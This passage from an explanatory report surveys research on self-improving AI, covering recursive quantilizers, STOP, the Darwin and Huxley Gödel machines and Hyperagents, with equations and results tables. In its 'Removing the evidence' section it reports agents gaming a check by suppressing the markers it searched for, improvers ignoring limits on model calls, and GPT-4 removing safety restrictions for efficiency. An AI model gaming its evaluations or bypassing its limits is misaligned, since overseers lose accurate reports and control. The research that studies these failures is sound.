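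The process can settle into more than one state. To simplify, suppose that each package is either good or bad, and that a new package is good exactly when at least two of the three that produced it are good. If *p* is the proportion of good packages in one round, the proportion in the next is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Round | Good packages, starting at 60% | Good packages, starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
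| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

Both final states score equally well by their own standards. The process magnifies whatever advantage one side had at the start, so the outcome depends on the starting distribution.

### Where the first version fell short

Demski compared the design with his own list of requirements and found two main failures. The first is that it cannot reinterpret people's feedback. The designer decides how a comment such as "that was wrong" changes the weights of the starting distributions, and that rule stays fixed even if the packages become much better at understanding what people mean.

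The other failure is that the starting distribution may escape supervision. Harmful packages in it could select innocent-looking packages with subtle faults for the next round. The harmful ones would then disappear, so marking them as bad at the end would have no effect. People could remove particular packages from the starting distribution directly, but nothing selected those packages, so the system would have no selector to learn to avoid. The first round therefore fills the role of the supervisor that Demski wanted to eliminate.

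*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) describes his revision. The packages are now systems that can answer any question, including "How should we judge systems like you?" People supply a large collection of feedback and a simple initial value function that takes the feedback literally. The first round uses this function to select systems, which then propose value functions for the next round. These new functions may interpret the same feedback more intelligently. After each round, the designers train a faster approximation of the results to limit the growth in computation.

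The process therefore starts from the literal reading of the feedback, and the more careful readings determine where it ends. If people see the system doing something stupid, they can add a correction, and the first round will reject systems that behave that way. No system judges itself, because each value function comes from a separately produced system.

### Risk that adds up

Demski gave reasons to doubt this version too. A quantilizer limits the risk of one choice, but the recursive process makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the next. If every round carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 rounds is about 63%. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved each round, the total could never exceed 2%. Demski suggested requiring such a reduction before each new round, but the systems from earlier rounds would have to estimate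 the risk. A system that underestimated it would let the process continue when it should stop.

The systems people want may also be rarer than the dangerous ones. Suppose one system in a million fits the feedback well and has good values, while ten in a million have values that are consistent but wrong. To find the good ones, *q* has to be about one in a million, but *c* is at least ten in a million. The bound *c*/*q* is then at least 10, so it rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1. Demski proposed searching only among systems similar to one that is already good, but similarity is hard to define. A system might give almost the same answers as a good one and still recommend a successor with the opposite values.

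By the end of the revision, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. He had offered the design only to show that his requirements might be possible to meet, and he reported no experiments with it.

### Objections and replies

In 2021, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed *Learning Normativity* as a trial of peer review for an online forum on AI alignment. They reported Demski's finding that the first design fell short, and also questioned the general strategy. They asked what would give feedback on how a learner applies a principle such as simplicity if the same learner applies it at every level. A learner that accepts feedback about itself would stop the regress, but the result would depend heavily on its initial beliefs, and two such learners might reach different conclusions about the same norms.

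The reviewers also questioned the language example, because journalists and novelists follow different standards and there may be no single correct English for a learner to approach. The reviewers did not consider these objections fatal, since a research agenda is meant to set out open problems, and they thought this one did that well.

Demski had already answered similar objections in discussions of the two posts. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, asked why a system should be able to handle feedback at levels where nobody ever gives any. Demski replied that the system should apply what it learns at the lower levels to the higher ones. A system that has to answer questions about every level compactly must reuse much of the same machinery, so a correction at the third level should affect the others. For instance, an objection to manipulating people applies at every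 level.

Shah also saw a dilemma. If the order of the feedback matters, a few early mistakes could teach the system to misread everything that follows. If the order does not matter, he could not see how the system would get better at interpreting feedback. Demski proposed restarting training whenever people add feedback. The first round would use all the feedback at once, and later rounds would reinterpret all of it. He admitted this would take too many resources in practice and offered it as an ideal to approximate. Shah was not convinced that this removed the problem, and the discussion ended there.

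This stemmed from a disagreement about whether the hierarchy is necessary. Shah preferred methods that work somewhat beyond current capabilities, with people watching for failures and repairing the methods as systems improve. Demski thought people who kept repairing one level after another would eventually want to automate the process. Shah's approach doesn't require a theory of infinitely many levels, but it does require people to notice each failure in time.

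Demski later returned to the question using logical induction. In *Complete Feedback*, a post in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, a trainer can insert any trader into a logical inductor's market. Rewards give feedback on only some of a learner's beliefs, whereas a new trader can bet on any of them. It can also oppose an existing trader by making the opposite trades. The trainer can therefore correct more of the learner's reasoning, but the method of setting prices is still fixed.

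### Consistent or correct?

Lipman's fixed point is complete and consistent, but he does not claim that it is correct. Adding higher levels cannot make it more accurate, because he requires that they leave the agent's view of its existing options unchanged. If the agent is wrong about how hard the manual is to find, it stays wrong until it looks for the manual and finds out.

In Demski's hierarchy, each level can change the judgements of the one before, so the result can be better or worse than the starting point. He says agreement between the levels is not enough. In a reply to one reader, he wrote that he wanted "consistency as a result of sufficiently humanlike deliberation". Judging the result therefore includes looking at how the system reached it. If two systems approve of themselves equally, we should prefer the one that started from sound judgements and improved them by steps that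 people would endorse. People can inspect the early steps but may not be able to follow the later ones.

Even if every starting point led to the same result, so that a good start was unnecessary for reaching it, the result could still be wrong. Suppose each evaluator removes half of the error it inherits, but all of them share a bias that adds 3 points. An initial error of 16 points becomes 11, then 8.5, then 7.25, and approaches 6. An initial error of zero becomes 3, then 4.5, and also approaches 6. The evaluators eventually agree wherever they began, but further rounds cannot reveal the remaining error because every evaluator contributes to it.

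The agent with the prize can be checked from outside the hierarchy, because whether the number is prime has one correct answer and the search for the manual has a definite cost. For norms, people's judgements are the main evidence and perhaps part of what makes an answer correct. If the reviewers are right that language has no single standard, two learners could end up with different rules for good writing without either being mistaken.

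## STOP and the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines: language-model programs that rewrite themselves

EURISKO and the success-story learners tested their changes instead of proving them useful, but they had to find a few good changes among many useless ones. A language model makes that search easier because, given a program and a description of its purpose, it can propose changes that a competent programmer might make. Many of the proposals are still wrong, so the system needs a way to decide which to keep.

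### Scoring an improver by what it improves

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model to improve the program that calls it. They call such a program an *improver*. It takes a task's scoring function u, an existing solution *s* and a language model L, and returns a new solution I(u, *s*, L). Both solutions are programs. They wrote a short first improver themselves. It shows the model the old solution and a description of the scoring function, asks for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest.

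To score an improver, STOP runs it on a set of tasks D and averages the scores of the solutions it returns:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, *s*, L))

The sum runs over every task in D, and |D| is the number of tasks. If an improver receives three programs that each score 50% and returns versions that score 55%, 60% and 80%, its own score is 65%. Zelikman and colleagues call this score the *meta-utility*. Since an improver is a program and û is a scoring function, an improver can also work on itself:

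I*ₜ* = I*ₜ*₋₁(û, I*ₜ*₋₁, L)

In each round, STOP gives the current improver its own code to improve, and the version it returns becomes the next improver. Unlike the success-story algorithm, STOP has no rule for going back to an earlier version, so one bad round can spoil later rounds.

The meta-utility comes closer to evaluating a learning procedure than an ordinary test score, because it depends on how well the improver improves other programs. But it measures only one round of improvement on those programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at the tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

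### Stronger and weaker models

In the main experiment, each solution was a program that had to predict labels for strings of ten bits. A label shows whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, but the program is not given those positions, and some of the labels it learns from are wrong. With GPT-4, the average meta-utility on new instances of this problem rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. It also fell with Mixtral, an open model, but more gradually, because most of Mixtral's changes were small and harmless.

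GPT-3.5 started with the better score, 65% to GPT-4's 61%, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more complex solutions that ran out of time. The starting score did not predict which model would be better at improving the improver. Only two models were compared, but one of GPT-3.5's mistakes suggests why a model can do well on the tasks and still be bad at self-improvement. It sometimes proposed altering each line of a program at random with a small probability. If the probability is 1%, a 10-line solution has a 90% chance of staying unchanged, but a 100-line improver has only a 37% chance, so a method that seems nearly harmless on the tasks can break the improver.

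Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and ran it on five new problems without further self-improvement.

| Problem | Starting solution | First improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging strings in a grid | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
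| Dividing a network in two | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Odd or even, with correct labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The new improver did better on all five problems, though only slightly on the second, so its gains were not specific to the original problem. GPT-4's improvers used search methods that are useful on many problems, such as keeping the best few attempts and developing each one further.

STOP never changes the language model's weights, so Zelikman and colleagues do not consider it full recursive self-improvement. An improver can find better ways to use GPT-4 but cannot improve GPT-4 itself. The meta-utility and the number of rounds are also fixed.

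### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, instead keep an archive of every working version of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The name refers to Darwin because the system produces variations and tests them, where the original Gödel machine would demand a proof. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting files. The system then repeats four steps:

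1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and describe one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few working children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its working children, its weight is:

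*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. Suppose the archive contains three agents.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

B is a little more likely to become a parent than A, despite its much lower score, because the system has not yet tried to build on it. Every agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent unless it solves every task.

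Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems that people reported in Python software) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51% on the same tasks. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The gain on all of Polyglot was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, perhaps partly because the best of many scores on a few tasks is often a lucky one.

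The agents made changes that a programmer would recognise. The first agent had to overwrite a whole file to edit it, but later agents could view part of a file and replace an exact piece of text. They could also make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose among them. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Some of these improvements carried over to other settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, although the run included no Polyglot tasks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the first agent. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the best Polyglot agent that model, it scored 36.8%, only slightly above the first agent's 35.6%. Some of its gains must therefore have depended on the model it evolved with.

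### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. In the first, the initial agent made every change, so no agent edited itself. The second kept no archive and always changed the latest working version. The third always changed the agent with the highest score. This imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another 2025 system, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes as promoting its best-scoring agent to make the next change.

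| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always change the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the SWE-bench score rose by only 3 points and the Polyglot score not at all, since one bad change could hold back every later version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

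Self-editing mattered less. The version in which the first agent made every change still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its ten-point lead over the reduced version is unlikely to be luck alone, unless the reduced version's results vary much more. But the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the version without self-editing, so the comparison does not show which would do better on the same budget.

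### Is a better coder a better improver?

Zhang and colleagues chose coding agents because changing a coding agent is a coding task. They assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. If they are right, the benchmark measures both coding ability and self-improvement, and the system does not need a separate evaluator for *improvement skill*, an agent's ability to produce better versions of itself or of another agent.

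One reason to doubt this assumption is that a benchmark task comes with a description of the problem, while an agent improving itself must also work out what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the separate language model decides what to change, following fixed instructions. The agents therefore need only the self-improvement skills that most resemble ordinary coding. Even if the assumption holds for them, it might fail for an agent that had to diagnose its own weaknesses.

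*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) re-examined the original runs and found no sign that better agents made better edits. When a parent scored 10 points higher, its edit's effect on the score was about 1.5 points worse, though the margin of error (from 3.5 points worse to 0.2 better) just includes no difference. The analysis measured the parent's quality on one half of the tasks and the edit's effect on the other half, so that a parent's lucky score would not make its edit look worse than it was.

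Self-editing did produce more working agents. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the first agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. The first agent also became less reliable as the code it edited became less like its own. Its success rate on SWE-bench fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, while the rate for self-editing rose from 43% to 55%. Over 80 attempts, rates of 49% and 33% would yield about 39 and 26 working agents, so self-editing gives the search more agents to choose from, even if the average edit is no better.

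As the agents changed, they became better at producing working successors, which is part of improvement skill. Other parts of that skill may have grown too. The easiest improvements probably came first, so later agents may have needed more skill to achieve the same gain. Researchers could separate skill from difficulty by having early and late agents edit the same program and comparing the results.

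*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from self-editing. Its agents revise themselves with access to records of earlier revisions. When the first agent made all the revisions instead, the average score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. With the GPT model, the fixed agent did slightly better in one line of descent. Removing the records lowered the averages by similar amounts, 2.1 and 2.9 points. SelfSearch uses different models and a different search from Zhang and colleagues, so its results do not contradict the 11-point gap they found, but they suggest that self-editing will not always help that much.

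### Removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in the language model. After a long exchange, the model sometimes reported results from a program it had not run. They scored each agent by how well it prevented this, with 2 as a perfect score. The scoring code searched the agent's records for certain marks that would reveal an invented result.

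One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another reached 2, the highest possible score, after only two changes, but it had not solved the problem. It had stopped producing the marks that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing wrong.

EURISKO's H59 had also gained a high rating by altering the records behind it. The Darwin Gödel Machine guarded against this more carefully by hiding the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. But the evidence still came from records that the agents could change. People discovered the trick by reading the agent's changes, since its score alone made it look like the best agent in the archive.

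STOP had similar trouble. Some of its improvers ignored limits on how often they could call the language model, and STOP selected them because they did better. An error in a scoring function allowed a solution to reach an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. In a separate test of 10,000 proposed improvements, GPT-4 removed a safety restriction in 0.42% of cases, and adding a warning to the code did not reduce the rate. The stated reason was usually efficiency.

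### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue against choosing parents by their own scores, because a high-scoring agent may have poor descendants and a weaker one may have much better descendants. They therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Their measure, *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP), is the score an agent's clade can expect to reach by the end of the search:

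CMP(*a*) = E[max U(*a*′)]

U(*a*′) is the share of tasks that agent *a*′ solves. The maximum covers every agent in the clade when the search ends, including *a* itself. E averages over the ways the search might go. This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end.

Nobody can know the CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

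Suppose agents P and Q have two children each, and every agent has taken 60 tests.

| | P's clade | Q's clade |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 30 passed (50%) | 24 passed (40%) |
| First child | 27 passed (45%) | 33 passed (55%) |
| Second child | 24 passed (40%) | 36 passed (60%) |
| Whole clade | 81 of 180 (45%) | 93 of 180 (52%) |

P is a better coder than Q, but both of P's children are worse than P, and both of Q's are better than Q. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be nearly twice as likely to pick P as Q, with weights of 0.167 and 0.090, whereas the clade estimate favors Q.

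The difference between the two methods is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the children are in the archive too. Q's second child scores 60% and has no children yet, so its weight in the Darwin Gödel Machine is 0.731, more than four times P's. That system would therefore probably follow Q's line as well. The clade estimate matters more when the search must choose which ancestor to branch from again, or when each agent has taken only a few tests. Pooling a family's results then gives a more reliable estimate than any one member's score.

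### What the correlations measure

Wang and colleagues measured how well the scores that guided each search correlated with the productivity of the agents' clades. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, which rely on an agent's own performance, the correlations on the two benchmarks ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. For the clade estimate, they were 0.63 and 0.78. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in clade productivity that a straight-line prediction accounts for, which is only 7 to 19% using an agent's own score and 40 to 61% using the clade estimate.

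A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is worth building on. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that good coders are good improvers, because children inherit their parents' code. If every edit added 2 points, regardless of which agent made it, parents that scored 30% and 50% would have children that scored 32% and 52%. The parents' scores would predict their children's perfectly, although neither parent was the better improver. Inheritance also explains how *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* could find no link between a parent's quality and the effect of its edits, while Wang and colleagues found a weak positive link between an agent's score and its descendants' success.

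The clade measure has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues describe it as capturing an agent's ability to improve itself, but it also depends on how good the agent was to begin with. If all agents take the same number of tests, an agent that scores 60% and has two children at 58% has a clade average of about 59%. An agent that scores 30% and has two children at 50% has an average of only about 43%, although each of its edits added 20 points and each of the first agent's edits lost 2. Favouring the stronger clade may still be right, especially near the end of the search, when all that matters is the best agent it can find.

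### From the measure to a search

Earlier systems gave each new agent a batch of tests as soon as they created it, so they would keep testing an agent even if it had failed its first nine tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses at each step whether to create a new agent or give an existing one a single further test. It creates an agent whenever N^α is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, for example, it adds an eleventh agent after 100 tests and a twenty-first after 400.

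To choose a parent, it uses *Thompson sampling*. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from those plausible given the results of the agent's clade, and picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible rates, so its agent is sometimes picked despite weak results. If P and Q were the only candidates, Q would have the higher draw about 90% of the time. The draws vary less as the search goes on, which concentrates the remaining effort on the best clades.

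The system chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses each agent's own results. It therefore tests good agents more often, so they count for more in their clade's average. This brings the estimate closer to the CMP, which depends on the best agent in the clade.

At the end, the system chooses the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, not the highest raw score. Suppose one agent has passed 3 tests out of 3 and another 50 out of 60. If the system starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, there is a 95% chance that the first agent's true rate is above 47% and the same chance that the second's is above about 74%, so it chooses the second.

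Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing every agent's true CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The theorem addresses a much easier problem than Schmidhuber's, because it assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs take no time, and that every self-modification costs the same. It does not show how closely a search would match those decisions using only estimates of CMP, which are all any real search has.

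### Results and computing cost

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine found scored 56.67%. Of the best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, one scored 50% and the other 53.33%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used 2.38 times less processor time. SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget, so it never completed its search.

The saving in time is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. The three scores are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, of which the agents would have solved 34, 32 and 30, and differences that small could be luck. The comparison also can't show how much of either advantage came from judging agents by their descendants, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine also schedules tests in a new way, testing agents one task at a time with the option of running many steps in parallel. Combining the older way of choosing parents with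 the new scheduling would separate the two effects.

One of its agents also did well outside the setting in which it evolved. The search had used GPT-5 mini on SWE-bench Verified. With the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks, the agent matched the best officially checked human-designed agents of the time. This is better evidence of a useful design than the agent's score in the search, because the search had not used that model or set of tasks to select it.

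### What these systems leave fixed

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, surveyed such systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They describe an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), in which θ is the language model's weights and Σ is the *scaffold*, the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The survey covers systems that train only the weights and systems that change only the scaffold. Changing the weights usually takes longer, costs more and is harder to undo than changing the scaffold, but it affects everything the agent does.

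STOP and the two Gödel machines change only the scaffold. They can make better use of what the model knows, for instance by giving it better tools or more attempts, but they cannot teach it to understand a problem that it always misunderstands. Their experiments are easier to interpret because the weights stay the same throughout, so any real improvement within a run must come from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues hope that later agents will also rewrite their own training programs. The weights would then no longer be fixed, and each experiment would cost much more.

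A system can also change its scaffold without changing how it improves. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore separates systems that modify the agent, such as STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine, from systems that modify the process of producing new agents, such as Hyperagents. The boundary is not entirely clear, because an agent that edits its editing tools has changed part of the process that produces new agents. Both Gödel machines are partly reflective learners, as this report uses the term. They test new versions of the agents that make the changes, but they judge those versions mostly by how well they code, and the agents cannot alter the rules for choosing parents or judging results.

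Zhang and colleagues kept the rule for choosing parents fixed because their computing budget was limited. An agent could edit the code for that rule as easily as any other, but testing a single new rule would require a whole search, and their search on SWE-bench had cost $22,000. Comparing ten rules once each at that price would have cost $220,000, and checking whether the best rule's result was due to chance would have cost more.

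## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that an agent gets better at improving itself as it gets better at coding. This is reasonable only when the agent's task is coding. An agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at editing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a system that could improve at any task a computer can do, and also improve its own method of improving. Two of them, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. They released the paper in March and revised it in November.

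In that earlier system, a language model decided what each agent should change by following instructions written for coding, and this step was fixed. A second system could have improved those instructions, but then its own design would have been fixed. Zhang and colleagues instead combined the agent and the procedure that improves it in one program, much as Schmidhuber collapsed his hierarchy of learners into a single level in 1994. This program, a *hyperagent*, contains a *task agent*, which does the task, and a *meta agent*, which modifies agents. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

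### One cycle

The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files, and its instruction is little more than "modify any part of the codebase". It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of steps left in the run. The system, called DGM-H, then repeats four steps:

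1. Choose a parent from an archive of working hyperagents.
2. Have the parent's meta agent edit a copy of the whole program.
3. Test the copy's task agent on a few tasks and, if it does well enough, on the rest.
4. Add the copy to the archive if it runs.

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, DGM-H favours parents with high scores and few working children, but it compares each score with the average of the three best. The Darwin Gödel Machine compared scores with 50%, so it barely distinguished between leading agents once they were all far above that. If the three best scores are 80%, 85% and 90%, the best agent is about 1.65 times as likely as the third to become a parent under the new rule, other things being equal. Under the old rule, it would be only 1.03 times as likely.

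Only the task agent receives a score, so an edit that improves the meta agent does not raise the score of the hyperagent that contains it. The edit helps only if that hyperagent's descendants have better task agents. The success-story algorithm credited early changes in a similarly indirect way. But a useless edit to the meta agent can also spread if its hyperagent happens to have a good task agent.

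In the main experiments, hyperagents cannot edit the language model's weights, the tasks, the evaluation, the number of steps or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts to keep the experiments safe, prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and make runs comparable. In Liu and Van Der Schaar's terms, an intrinsic loop runs inside an extrinsic one.

### Paper review and robot rewards

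Each run had 100 steps and two kinds of task. In paper review, the task agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its torso as high as possible. A function that rewards only height teaches the robot to stand tall, which scores 0.348, but jumping can score higher.

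Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. The table gives the median score on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
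| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much better the system became at judging papers. The first hyperagent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. About half of the papers had been accepted, and at one point in a run, an agent that predicted "accept" for 99% of them was right 49% of the time. An agent can therefore score about 0.5 by always answering "accept" in the required format. The remaining rise, from roughly 0.5 to 0.7, is improvement at judging papers.

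This also changes the meaning of the comparison with the frozen meta agent. A median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that got no papers right, probably because it still had the format wrong after 100 steps. The frozen meta agent had access to the test results, but its instruction didn't tell it to study them. Early on, the editable meta agents wrote code that read the results before making changes, a step that a programmer could have added to the frozen agent's instruction in one sentence.

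The hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore a more demanding comparison. Its improvement procedure was also fixed, but its instructions included a description of the task and a report of the results. DGM-H had higher medians on both tasks, and its agents almost always made the robot jump, while the adapted system's agents often only made it stand tall. The differences in score were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the two systems are equal. With five pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach significance at the usual 5% level only if all five pairs differ in the same direction.

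The results support the claim that a system can discover an improvement procedure about as good as one that people adapted to the task, but they do not show that it can discover a better one. In coding, where the original system's assumption is plausible, making the procedure editable brought no visible advantage. DGM-H rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

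### Measuring improvement skill

A high final score could come from a good task agent, a good meta agent or a long search. To isolate the meta agent, Zhang and colleagues defined *improvement@k*, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent M, give it a task agent A, and let it produce up to *k* new task agents from A and A's descendants:

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

They pick the best agent by its score on a separate set of validation tasks and use the test tasks only to measure the result. If A scores 0.20 and the agent picked from fifty new ones scores 0.45, imp@50 is 0.25. M stays unchanged while it makes all the edits, so imp@50 does not include any improvement in M.

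The researchers took hyperagents from the five runs on paper review and robot rewards and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The grader assigns each solution one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

From each run, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants improved most over it, rather than the highest-scoring one. For each descendant, they subtracted the original agent's score from the descendant's, multiplied the difference by 0.6 for every generation between them, and then averaged the results. An agent at 60% whose children all score 58% gets −1.2 points, and one at 30% whose children all score 50% gets 12. This criterion therefore ranks the second agent higher, the opposite of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade average. However, an agent that starts with a low score may have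 easier gains to find.

Importantly, Zhang and colleagues transferred the two halves of the hyperagent separately, by replacing either the modified task agent or the modified meta agent with its original version. The table shows imp@50 for each of the five runs.

| Run | Neither transferred | Task agent only | Meta agent only | Both transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
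| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.0 | 0.100 | 0.620 | 0.630 |
| 95% interval | 0.0–0.130 | 0.0–0.560 | 0.550–0.660 | 0.540–0.630 |

This separates improvement skill from task skill much better than the correlations for the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines did, since inherited code could also have produced those correlations. The runs with neither half transferred and the runs with only the meta agent transferred start with the same task agent, which scores zero, and use the same language model, tasks and number of steps. The only planned difference is the meta agent's code, so that code must account for the gain of 0.620, compared with no gain for the original meta agent.

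The transferred task agents also scored about zero at mathematics grading before any changes, so their experience with papers and robots did not help directly. In one run, the original meta agent then raised a transferred task agent to 0.56, slightly above the worst result with a transferred meta agent, but it made no progress in two others.

Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 0.590 on paper review, but their median imp@50 was 0.0 when they had to produce mathematics graders. Doing well at one task had not made them good at improving agents for another. However, their fixed instructions may be partly responsible, since the agents could not choose which part of the program to change.

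### What the gain of 0.630 consists of

The mathematics graders also started at zero because the scoring program could not read their output format. Suppose the first grader would have scored 0.50 with readable output. Then 0.50 of the 0.630 would come from repairing the format and only 0.13 from better grading. Zhang and colleagues do not report that score, so the true split is unknown.

Repairing the format still takes improvement skill, because the meta agent has to notice from the results that every answer failed, find the reason and change the right code. The original meta agent usually failed to do this in 50 attempts, while the transferred ones succeeded in every run. But the test may reward this one ability so heavily that it barely measures whether a meta agent can find subtler faults. A fairer test of that would start every meta agent from a grader that already produced readable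 answers.

One further experiment did start from such a grader, ProofAutoGrader, which the benchmark's creators had designed. After 200 steps with a transferred meta agent, the score on the test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Most of the gain came from recognising nearly correct and partly correct solutions, which ProofAutoGrader tended to mark as simply right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not give the same grader to an untrained meta agent, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from using a transferred one.

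Some steps may also have used more computing than others. The imp@50 metric counts the agents produced, not the computing used to produce them, and a meta agent can rewrite itself to call the language model more often within a step, up to a time limit. If a transferred meta agent makes three attempts per step and keeps the best, it gets 150 attempts where the original gets 50. This could be a sensible change, but the improvement would come from using more computing. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which evolving an agent's surrounding program did not consistently beat giving the agent more computing at the time of the task, when both had the same budget.

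Mathematics grading also resembles paper review, one of the earlier tasks, more than the phrase "new domain" suggests. Both tasks require a language model to judge a long technical document and choose from a short list of verdicts. A meta agent that had learned to check whether a reviewer accepted nearly everything could use the same check on a grader. Transfer from paper review to a task such as scheduling deliveries would be a harder test.

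### A head start or faster learning?

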